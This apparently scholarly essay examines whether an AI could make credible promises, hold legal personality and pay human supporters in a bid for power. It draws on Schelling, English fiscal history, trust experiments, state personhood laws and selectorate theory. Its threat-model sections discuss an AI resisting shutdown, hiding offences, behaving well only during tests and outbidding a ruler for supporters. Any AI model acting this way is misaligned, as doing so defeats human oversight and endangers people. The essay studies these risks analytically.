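People can't tell from an actor's good record on small decisions what it will do when it could gain a lot by betraying someone. They therefore often look for something the actor would lose by breaking its word. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explains why having something to lose can be an advantage. Textbooks list the right to sue and the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. The right to be sued lets a company make promises that others will believe, because they have a remedy if it defaults. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts.

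Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both men know he would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Both would be better off if the prisoner could make himself punishable, and Schelling suggests he might do so by confessing to something he could be blackmailed for.

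A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt the person who made it. *Punishability* means having something of value that others can take away after a broken promise. An AI that hoped to gain power by bargaining would have to make many promises, including the promise to reward its supporters, which the economist Roger Myerson put at the centre of his model of leadership.

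### How the English Crown became able to borrow

The best-known historical case is the English Crown. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan, and the lenders had to wait until 1628. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, William and Mary replaced James II on terms set by Parliament. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that these terms made the Crown's promises believable. The monarch could no longer dismiss judges at will, or change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, where wealthy people had representatives. Two kings had already lost their thrones within living memory, so the threat to remove a third was credible.

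Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. The Crown gained this borrowing power because its opponents had forced it to give up other powers.

The main criticism, made by Sussman and Yafeh (2006) in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, is that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. Britain's rates were also no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

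Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates did fall in the 1690s for both long-term and short-term loans when the two are examined separately, but he puts more weight on how much the Crown could borrow. Lenders who distrust a government mostly lend it less rather than charge it more, because a higher rate would give it more reason to default. By his figures, England had no long-term funded debt until 1693 and £29.6 million by 1715. War explains why the Crown wanted so much money but not why lenders were willing to supply it, so the amounts borrowed support North and Weingast better than the interest rates do.

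### When honesty pays

An actor can be punished without a court. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because cheating would end future dealings worth more than the immediate gain.

Suppose a merchant can gain *g* by cheating a customer today. If she does, people stop dealing with her, which costs her *l* in every later period. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the next period compared with the present one. The loss in the next period then counts as *ld* today, the loss in the period after that as *ld*², and so on. The whole series adds up to *l* × *d*/(1 − *d*), so honesty pays if

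*g* ≤ *l* × *d*/(1 − *d*), which is the same as *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*).

If cheating gains 100 and costs 10 a period, *d* must be at least 100/110, or 0.909. If people detect cheating only half the time, the expected cost falls to 5 a period and *d* must be at least 100/105, or 0.952. The threshold is the same for a merchant who plans to keep cheating until someone catches her.

| Gain from cheating | Loss per later period | Chance of detection | Lowest *d* at which honesty pays |
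|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 0.909 |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 0.952 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100% | 0.990 |

The weight *d* reflects both the merchant's patience and the chance that she will still be in business. A perfectly patient merchant with a 10 per cent chance of leaving the trade each period has a *d* of 0.9, so she would cheat for a gain of 100. If she knows which period will be her last, nothing deters her from cheating in that period.

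The table also shows why Schelling recommends breaking large bargains into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may each be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep their own money. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

### What an AI would need

A penalty can restrain an AI only if it reaches the party that cheated, which requires that party to have a continuing identity. A developer may replace the model behind a product every few months and keep the name. If customers stop using the product after the model that cheated them has been replaced, they punish the developer and perhaps a newer model. An AI might also abandon a damaged name and start again under a new one, as people do online where pseudonyms are easy to create.

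Suppose a thousand copies of a system each deal with their own customers, and customers abandon all of them if they catch one cheating. The loss rises from 10 to 10,000 a period, so honesty becomes the better choice at a *d* of only about 0.01. This holds only if the copy tempted to cheat counts the other copies' losses as its own. If all thousand copies cheated at once, the gain would also be a thousand times larger, and the threshold would return to 0.909.

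The AI would also need something to lose. Schelling mentions a contractor who has no assets to pay damages, in a country that doesn't imprison debtors. However sincere he is, he may be unable to strike a bargain. An AI that earns no wages and owns nothing is in much the same position, and a legal remedy would depend on granting AI systems legal personality. The public seems reluctant to let them own things. When Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked Americans about allowing AI systems and robots to hold assets, the average answer was −0.96 on a five-point scale centred on zero.

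An AI without property could still lose its permissions, its users or its running time. These losses would restrain it only if it cared about the future. A system that aims only to complete its current task has a *d* close to zero, because nothing that happens afterwards matters to it. Such a system might still be honest because of its training, but a customer who relied on that honesty would be trusting its character rather than its fear of losing her business.

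An AI's broken promises could be easier to detect than a person's. A developer can record everything a system writes and every payment it makes, while few employers could watch an employee so closely. But a record of an action doesn't always show whether it broke a promise. Schelling gives the example of a government that agrees to increase exports "as much as possible". If exports then fall, nobody can easily tell whether the government broke its word or had bad luck. It would be just as hard to tell whether an AI had kept a promise to run an economy in everyone's interest.

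### Trust where nobody can punish

People often trust others whom they have no way to punish. Economists study this with the *trust game*, in which one player receives some money and may send part of it to a second player. The experimenter usually triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes that people typically send about half their money, even when they play only once. A selfish second player would return nothing, so senders must be relying on something other than that player's fear of punishment, such as a sense of fairness.

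Earlier studies frequently found that people trust algorithms less than they trust other people, according to *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. They had 2,905 people play five economic games, including a simplified trust game, in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. Participants trusted a human's decision 74 per cent of the time and ChatGPT's 62 per cent. A human participant received the winnings in either case, so the gap was due to who made the decision.

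In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had participants play a game once, for real money, against either a person or an AI described as weighing outcomes much as people do. The first player could either secure 30 points for each player or trust the second player, who could then give them 70 points each or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

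| | Trusted a human | Trusted an AI | Repaid a human's trust | Repaid an AI's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 74% | 78% | 75% | 34% |
| **Japan** | 68% | 79% | 66% | 56% |

People in both countries trusted the AI at least as often as a person. But Americans were less than half as likely to repay its trust, and those who took advantage of it reported little guilt (0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 2.5 in Japan). An AI that trusted these Americans would have earned about 24 points on average, less than the safe 30. So an AI trying to gain power by bargaining might need the right to sue as much as the right to be sued, because people may feel free to cheat it. However, the data are from 2021 and earlier, before most people had used a capable chatbot.

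Newer systems may be able to overcome some of this reluctance by talking. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Participants had a new partner in every round and exchanged messages before choosing. When the researchers instructed AI agents to balance their own interest with the common one, participants cooperated with them about as often as with people, even though they knew the agents were machines. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. Since partners never met again, fear of losing a partner's future cooperation cannot explain the result. Participants still broke promises to every type of agent more often than to people.

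Making a chatbot seem more human is a less reliable method. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave 2,400 people in six countries chatbots whose manners were either more or less human, then had the participants play a trust game. The human manners did not consistently raise trust, and their effects differed between countries.

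These experiments refute the claim that trust always requires an actor who can be punished, but they do not show that people would trust an unpunishable actor with much. The American players in Karpus and colleagues' games could win a bonus of about two dollars, whereas lenders to the Stuart kings risked fortunes and, on Cox's account, made no voluntary long-term loans. The comparison between humans and AI also provides little evidence about punishment, because the human players could not be punished either.

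### Whom people want to punish

When an AI does harm, many people want to punish it even though they doubt that this would work. Lima and colleagues gave 3,315 US residents a short account of a harmful act in medicine or war by a person, an AI program or a robot. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants' average wish to punish was 2.41 for the human and 1.42 for the machines. They thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.54, against 1.92 for the human). On a scale centred on zero, they disagreed that punishing a machine would deter future offences (−0.75) or satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89), but tended to think the machine would learn from its mistake (0.55).

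Participants also blamed the people and companies around the machine. They held a supervisor more responsible when the machine worked under supervision, and other parties, such as the manufacturer, more responsible when it was fully autonomous. The accounts were invented and left out most of what a court would hear, so participants' answers were first reactions rather than considered verdicts.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*, the difficulty of finding the right person to blame when a system learns from experience and nobody can fully predict or control what it will do. People normally blame someone only if that person knew what was happening and could have prevented it. Suppose a hospital's AI recommends a fatal dose. The programmers never wrote a rule about that drug, and the doctor could not see how the system reached its answer. Each has a partial excuse, and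 the machine is a poor target for blame. John Danaher added a *retribution gap*, in which people want a wrongdoer to suffer but no suitable one exists.

Critics think the gap is largely a matter of choice. Lima and colleagues summarise Henrik Skaug Sætra's argument that people who decide to use a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for that decision. This answers the moral question well but helps less in practice, because the decision to use a hospital's AI usually involves a developer, a purchasing committee, a manager and a regulator, and each can blame the others.

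In practice, whoever was closest may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors said she had been watching a television programme on her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her job was to supervise a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of work.

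An official who signs whatever an AI recommends is in a similar position. Punishing her may satisfy the public, but it doesn't make the AI's promises more credible if she couldn't change what it did.

### Punishing the developer

Punishing the developer makes more sense than punishing the AI, because the developer can change the system and has money to lose. English constitutional history has a precedent for punishing one party for the acts of another. Parliament could threaten to dethrone a king who misused public money, but Cox notes that this was dangerous, and cutting off his funds in wartime might lose the war. Parliament eventually settled on a rule that the king must always act on the advice of ministers, who took the blame for it. If Parliament objected to the advice, it could force the ministers out by threatening to withhold money.

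The arrangement worked because the king needed ministers, and they could refuse to do what he wanted. A developer can likewise guarantee its system's promises as long as it controls the system. A shopkeeper who accepts an order from an AI agent because she could sue its developer is trusting the developer. That trust could be enough for the AI to handle a great deal of business. It would not help an AI that had escaped its developer's control, because fining the developer would not affect the AI. It would also help little if the harm exceeded what the developer could pay.

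### Retraining, shutdown and inspection

Retraining an AI after an offence, like recalling a car with faulty brakes, may prevent a repeat and give people good reason to trust the product more. But the threat of retraining or shutdown makes an AI's promise credible only if the AI counts either one as a loss when deciding whether to cheat. Such an AI would also have a reason to hide its offences and to stop people from shutting it down, which is one of the two reasons Bales gives for an AI to want power over people. Making an AI punishable might therefore make it more dangerous.

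Inspection avoids this problem because it doesn't require the AI to fear anything. If engineers could reliably read a system's intentions, people could believe its promises without any threat behind them. Engineers can already put copies of the same system through thousands of invented temptations and see what they do, which is impossible with a human official. But a system might recognise the tests and behave well only during them, and no current method can rule this out.

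Inspectors also need to be able to act on what they find. Cox argues that Parliament's audits of royal spending would have been wasted effort without a credible way to punish misuse. If inspectors found a problem with an AI before it went into service, they would not have to punish anyone, but they would need the authority to keep it out of service.

Another option is to limit what an actor could gain by betraying trust. Schelling notes that if two countries want to keep an island out of military use but can't trust each other's promises, they may have to make the island useless. Similarly, a city could give an AI control of payments but make it technically unable to pay anyone outside an approved list.

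The city could also grant powers for short periods, as Parliament did with William III. It first gave him the customs revenue for only six months. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could let lapse made up about 7 per cent of James II's annual income and about 69 per cent of William's. An AI's authority to spend could expire every six months unless the council renewed it. The expiry would be an effective check only while the council could manage without the AI.

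## Checking what an AI can own, sign and hold in law

A court can take damages only from a party that owns something, and a creditor can sue only a party that the law recognises. This recognition is called *legal personality*, and it allows its holder to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings, companies, cities and a river in New Zealand have it. No AI system has it in the United States, the European Union or Argentina, and several American states have passed laws to keep it that way. But an AI can already do a great deal of business through a person or company that has it.

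### Present law in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company's AI agent orders a thousand chairs. According to the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, the order binds the company under Delaware law if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority comes from the company's own documents, and apparent authority from what the company has led the supplier to believe. The same rule decides whether an officer's signature binds the company. American lawyers generally regard the program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the contract is between the company and the supplier. The company would own the chairs, and it would be the one to sue if they never arrived.

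Responsibility for harm also falls on people and companies. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Some positions are open only to humans. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that since April 2026 Delaware has expressly barred non-human entities from holding a licence as a nurse or physician.

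In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the idea went no further. The blogger Lopušek observes in *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?* that the EU's AI Act instead regulates AI and leaves responsibility with people and firms. Member states decide who may run a company, and German law, for example, requires the managing director of a limited company to be human. El Cronista reported that Argentine law does not provide for companies without persons behind them, though the government has proposed to change this.

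| Can an AI… | United States | European Union | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| **own property?** | No | No | No, but a bill would let an AI-run company do so |
| **make a contract?** | Only for a person or company | Only for a person or company | Only for a person or company |
| **sue or be sued?** | No | No | No |
| **direct a company?** | Not as a corporate director | National law decides; not in Germany | No, but a bill would allow it |
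| **hold elected office?** | Not in Congress, whose members must be citizens | Not in the European Parliament, for the same reason | Not in Congress, for the same reason |

Albania is outside the EU, but its Constitutional Court took a similar view when it called Diella a platform without legal personality.

### State laws against AI personality

By June 2026, legislators in at least nine American states had proposed or passed laws denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Kentucky legislators did the same later that year.

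| State | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals and natural features | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
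| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled |
| Ohio | Would also stop AI from owning property or leading a business | Three committee hearings in late 2025 |
| Missouri | Would do much the same as Ohio's bill | A Senate committee heard one version in March 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Would deny legal status to a list of non-human things, including AI | Pending in June 2026 |
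| Kentucky | Would deny AI personhood | Proposed in September 2026 |

Tennessee's law, which the tracking site FastDemocracy lists as Public Chapter 781, is the newest of the four in force. Its sponsors cite companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run AI systems for public office, in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's bill got no further than the Senate's list of pending business. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring back some of his AI proposals.

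Ohio's H.B. 469, among the broadest of the bills, would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The Missouri Senate's version would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*).

Many sponsors want to stop companies from blaming their software. Kentucky's proposal would prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Washington's bill instead responded to a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights, and it covers AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

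The Regulatory Review objects that none of these measures expires or requires legislators to review it as the science of AI develops. This matters less because a later legislature can repeal any of them. Until then, their main effect is to stop courts and officials from recognising an AI as a person. Even without them, an AI would have no legal personality, because no legislature has conferred it.

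### A company with nobody in it

Legislators can deny legal personality to software while still allowing it for companies that do whatever the software decides. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, expressly preserves the status of corporations and other business entities that the state already recognised.

The law has treated companies as persons for centuries, even though they have no bodies. Lopušek's example is the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, which could own ships, sue and owe money. He adds that the arrangement had a safeguard, because someone behind the company always had something to lose. A shareholder could lose money and a director could go to prison.

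In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American law may already allow a company that no human owns or controls. The owners of a *limited liability company* (LLC), called members, can arrange its affairs largely as they like in an operating agreement. A founder could set up an LLC whose agreement requires it to act on the decisions of a piece of software, and then leave. If the company survives without members, the software controls a legal person that can own property and go to court. The software has no rights of its own, but for most purposes it could rely on the company's.

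Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepted the argument in 2018 and found it alarming. He expected these "algorithmic entities" to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. A registered company would also give the software an identity that hid the fact that no people were behind it. LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this, because governments seldom know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to wherever the rules are loosest.

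The main doctrinal objection is that LLC statutes typically dissolve a company that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern treats this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Critics reply that legislators wrote these rules so that a business could be passed on or wound up after its owner died, and that a judge would not read them as permission for a company without owners. An operating agreement is also an agreement between members, so it is unclear whose agreement it would be after all the members had left. No court appears to have accepted Bayern's argument.

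An AI could get most of the same benefit from a company with one inattentive member. Such a company is lawful. The member could step in at any time, but might have no reason to as long as the money kept coming.

### Proposals for AI-run companies

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that an AIC could own property, make contracts and litigate in its own name as its AI directed, with no directors, managers or employees. It would need a single member to fund it, who would normally not be liable for its debts unless they left it short of capital or used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking.

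The draft limits AICs to a 30-month pilot under a state committee. Each applicant would have to show that it could shut its AI agent down. The AIC would have to tell customers that they were dealing with an autonomous entity, and keep logs for inspection. The legislature has not yet voted on the bill, and could take it up when it returns in January 2027. To pass, the bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

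Supporters argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity makes an AI's conduct traceable and gives injured people a definite party to claim damages from. One of these supporters runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with Delaware, so they have an interest in the outcome. Delaware also has a financial interest. It earns more than $2 billion a year from company fees and taxes, about a third of its revenue, and its Secretary of State has said that income from AICs is one reason for the project. This fits LoPucki's expectation that places will compete to register such companies.

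Fasken describes critics who see no need to remove the humans. Besides damages, the fear of prison, dismissal or disgrace may deter a manager. The critics also doubt that inspectors could rely on the logs if the AI could alter them.

Capital requirements may protect the public less than they appear to. In an abstract posted in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), the economist Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split a business among many of them. An owner with £1 million in one AI-run company could lose all of it in a serious accident. If she spreads the business over a hundred companies with £10,000 each, one accident costs her at most £10,000, however many people it hurts. If all hundred run on the same model, a single defect could cause accidents at all of them at once. Zucca therefore thinks the developer's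 incentives matter most, yet under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

Argentina's President Javier Milei has proposed a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional. The bill, which was before Congress in July 2026, would still make a human answerable for the corporation's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari responded by asking who would go to prison. Lopušek reports that Harari also worried that a software director facing bankruptcy might do almost anything to avoid it, because bankruptcy would be its equivalent of death.

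### A game between people and an AI

So far, the case for AI-run companies has been about commerce and liability. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm done to them would make a catastrophic conflict with people less likely.

The players in their game are humanity and an AI that has somewhat different goals, can plan strategically and is at least moderately capable of acting in the world. Each can leave the other alone or try to permanently disempower or destroy it. The law currently treats the AI as its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent, so the developer has a reason to switch the system off or reprogram it. Either action would stop the AI from achieving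 its current goals, so the AI has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to act against it.

The table shows a game of this kind with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is people's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 from peace. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

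Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with further punishment does little, because it already expects people to switch it off. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty either, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

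Small bargains are different because both sides gain from each one. People might give an AI some computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. An attack would end all such trade. Let *V* be the value to each side of all the trade it expects if both keep the peace. Peace is then worth 3 + *V* to each side and a surprise attack is worth 5, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner if *V* is greater than 2. If trade brings each side 0.25 per period and each side values each period at 0.9 times the one before, *V* is 0.25/(1 − 0.9), or 2.5, and peace is worth 5.5.

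Trade does not completely remove the danger, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The two sides are now in much the same position as the two colonels deciding whether to join a coup. If *q* is the chance that the other side will attack, keeping the peace is better only when *q* is less than (*V* − 2)/(*V* − 1). This threshold is one in three when *V* is 2.5 and eight in nine when *V* is 10, so trade has to be worth a lot to keep the peace between parties who strongly suspect each other.

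### When the AI no longer needs to trade

Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become a very powerful one. An AI that kept its earnings could pay for more copies of itself, as Karnofsky describes. If it grew strong enough that attacking a peaceful humanity was worth 10 to it instead of 5, then peace, worth 5.5, would no longer deter it. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AI would know that.

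Salib and Goldstein reply partly with the economic principle of *comparative advantage*. Even an AI that was better than people at everything would have limited time. If it could use an hour either for drug research worth £1,000 or for paperwork that would take a person two hours, it would do better to pay the person £100 to do the paperwork and carry on with the research. They therefore expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than many people think.

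The example depends on the AI's time being scarce. If running another copy for an hour cost £10, the AI would pay a person no more than £10 for the paperwork. Comparative advantage also shows only that the AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, and a strong enough AI might gain more by taking their power stations than by trading.

Salib and Goldstein also reply that rights make duties enforceable, because a court could fine an AI that owned property. They don't claim that this removes the risk, and they identify many ways conflict could still happen. Fines work only while courts are strong enough to collect them. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose therefore look most useful in the middle range of ability where, on Bales's account, an AI might want power over people.

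Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject personhood for advanced AI systems as unjustified and disastrous, and want humans to stay in control of them. Others who worry about AI safety fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law would still permit a mandatory off-switch, even for an AI with a fundamental right to exist. Courts already balance rights against one another, and a suspension that preserved the system's state could be reversed, unlike deletion. Suspension instead of deletion would also give the AI less to fear from people, though it would still have some reason to resist a suspension with no end date.

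### Personality in pieces

The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose don't include a vote, and legislators can grant some rights without granting all of them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers to solve practical problems. They ask which rights and duties would be useful for a particular system in a particular setting, not what an AI really is or whether it is conscious. A community could make an AI punishable without letting it vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it has feelings.

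Maritime law offers a precedent for giving an AI legal duties. When a ship causes enormous damage, its owner may be hidden behind foreign companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and runs for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could similarly seize its money or suspend its software. New Zealand's Whanganui River offers a precedent for giving an AI rights. Parliament made the river a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. A family or small community might come to feel a similar duty to an AI that had taught its children for generations.

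For any of this to work, the entity must be *addressable*, meaning that others can identify it, reach it and make it face consequences for its actions. This is harder for software than for a ship, because a harbour master can keep a ship at the quay, but a program may have copies in several countries. Leibo and colleagues suggest official registration or a cryptographic identity. These would help with an AI that had reasons to stay registered, perhaps because banks required it, but much less with one trying to avoid being found.

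The theory describes lawmakers' behavior well. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah have denied personhood to AI but adopted laws declaring embryos people. The theory is less helpful on whether the pieces of the bundle would stay separate. An AI with property could hire lawyers and lobbyists to ask for the rest. Ships and rivers have never done this because they act only through people, whereas an AI could read the court papers and instruct a lawyer itself.

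### Acting under someone else's name

The law does little to limit what an AI without legal personality can do through a person willing to sign for it, but it gives the AI no protection if that person stops cooperating. If the owner of a company follows her AI's advice to buy a warehouse, the purchase is as valid as any other. If she later decides to sell the warehouse against the AI's advice, the AI has no claim to it and no court will hear its objection.

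An AI that asked an associate to hold its money would be in a weaker position, because the associate could keep the money and the AI could not sue. Many of the Americans who played Karpus and colleagues' trust game for real money felt free to cheat a machine. Regular payments would keep the associate honest only while they were worth more to him than the money he held, so the AI would have to pay him more as it entrusted more to him.

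Liability gives owners some reason to supervise. A Californian company can't blame its AI in court, so it risks its own money whenever it lets the system act unchecked. That reason is weaker for an owner who has put the AI in a company with few assets, and weaker still for someone who has nothing to lose. Laws such as Idaho's don't affect either owner, because on paper a human or a company made every decision. To judge how much an AI's lack of standing limits it, an assessor would need to know who can withdraw its authority to sign and whether that person has ever refused its requests.

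## Working out whether an AI could recruit and pay supporters

An AI that could spend a company's money would still need people willing to do what it paid them to do. Human rulers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they have to share what they gain from power with the people who keep them there. Two formal models describe how much a ruler must share and why supporters believe the ruler's promises. Both models concern human leaders, so any conclusions about AI have to be inferred from them.

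### Whom a leader has to pay

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) formally sets out *selectorate theory*, which describes a political system mainly by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine the size of W. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a few dozen generals and officials.

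The leader can spend revenue on *public goods*, which benefit everyone, or on *private goods*, which go only to chosen people. National defence and the rule of law are mostly public goods, while bribes and state-granted monopolies are private ones. The leader keeps any revenue left over.

Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. The theory therefore predicts that leaders who depend on a few people will buy them off, and that leaders who depend on many will govern better, whatever their character.

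### Why supporters stay loyal for little pay

A challenger can offer the leader's supporters the entire treasury and still fail to win them over, because once in power he will want to surround himself with people he likes and trusts, and those who helped him may not be among them. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W/S. In a talk at Harvard, transcribed in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that rivals make a very big offer today but "can't credibly commit to keep you in their winning coalition tomorrow".

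A simplified case leaves out public goods and personal liking for the current leader. Let *R* be the revenue in each period, *x* the usual pay of one supporter, and *d*, as for the merchant tempted to cheat, the weight given to the next period. Staying loyal is worth *x*/(1 − *d*) over time. Defecting brings an equal share of the whole budget once, then a W/S chance of the usual pay in every later period. The leader has to pay just enough to make the two equal:

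*x*/(1 − *d*) = *R*/W + (*d*/(1 − *d*))(W/S)*x*

Solving for *x* and multiplying by W gives the leader's total wage bill:

W*x* = (1 − *d*)*R*/(1 − *d*W/S)

With *R* = 1,000, *W* = 10 and *d* = 0.9, the leader pays supporters a total of about 101 if the selectorate has 1,000 members and about 182 if it has 20, and keeps the rest. Supporters cost less in the larger selectorate because a defector would have only a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place with the challenger, compared with 50 per cent in the smaller one.

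Patient supporters are also cheaper, because they care more about the later payments that only the current leader can promise. If *d* fell to 0.5 in the larger selectorate, the bill would rise to about 503. A challenger would therefore do best among people who need money soon.

### What an AI challenger would have to offer

Suppose the challenger is an AI and the supporters think there is only an even chance that its first payment will arrive. This halves the term *R*/W in the equation and therefore the current leader's bill, which falls to about 50 in the large selectorate and 91 in the small one. Distrust of the AI thus saves the leader money, and the supporters' distrust would be reasonable if they could not sue the AI or take anything from it.

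An AI might have an advantage in its later promises, however. The amount a current leader must pay supporters depends on a defector's chance of being kept on by the challenger, which is W/S for an ordinary challenger. If an AI challenger could convince people that the chance was higher, the leader would have to pay much more.

| Chance that the challenger keeps a defector | Leader's total bill, out of 1,000 |
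|---|---|
| 1% | 101 |
| 50% | 182 |
| 90% | 526 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

In the last row, the leader has to hand over all the revenue to survive. Human challengers struggle to promise defectors a lasting place because they have friends, relatives and people from their home town to reward. An AI has no relatives, as Diella's avatar told the Albanians. But it might prefer machines that share its goals to any human supporter, in which case a human defector's chance of staying would be close to zero.

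An AI with its own money could outbid the leader, but this would be expensive. A leader who paid out the entire revenue would give each of the ten supporters 100 per period, worth 1,000 over time. To beat that in the large selectorate, the AI would need almost 10,000 at the start, or nearly ten times the state's revenue per period. An AI already in power would be hard to outbid for the same reason if it didn't spend revenue on luxuries, because it could afford to pay supporters far more than most human rulers do. However, it might want to spend some of that revenue on computing power.

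Early supporters have often been right to worry about being replaced. *Political Life Cycles*, a 2026 extension of the theory by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, gives the example of Fidel Castro, who appointed 21 cabinet ministers after his victory in 1959. Two were gone by the end of that year, and four more went in 1960. In North Korea, Kim Jong-un removed the uncle who had helped him gain power.

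In the original model, new leaders find out at once whom they like. Melnick and colleagues assume that leaders learn this slowly, because supporters try to seem likeable and leaders assure everyone that they are safe. Supporters who survive the early reshuffles grow more confident of their places, so the leader can pay them less over time. An AI that could read its supporters' messages might learn much faster than a human leader. Its first recruits would then face an earlier purge and should ask for more money in advance.

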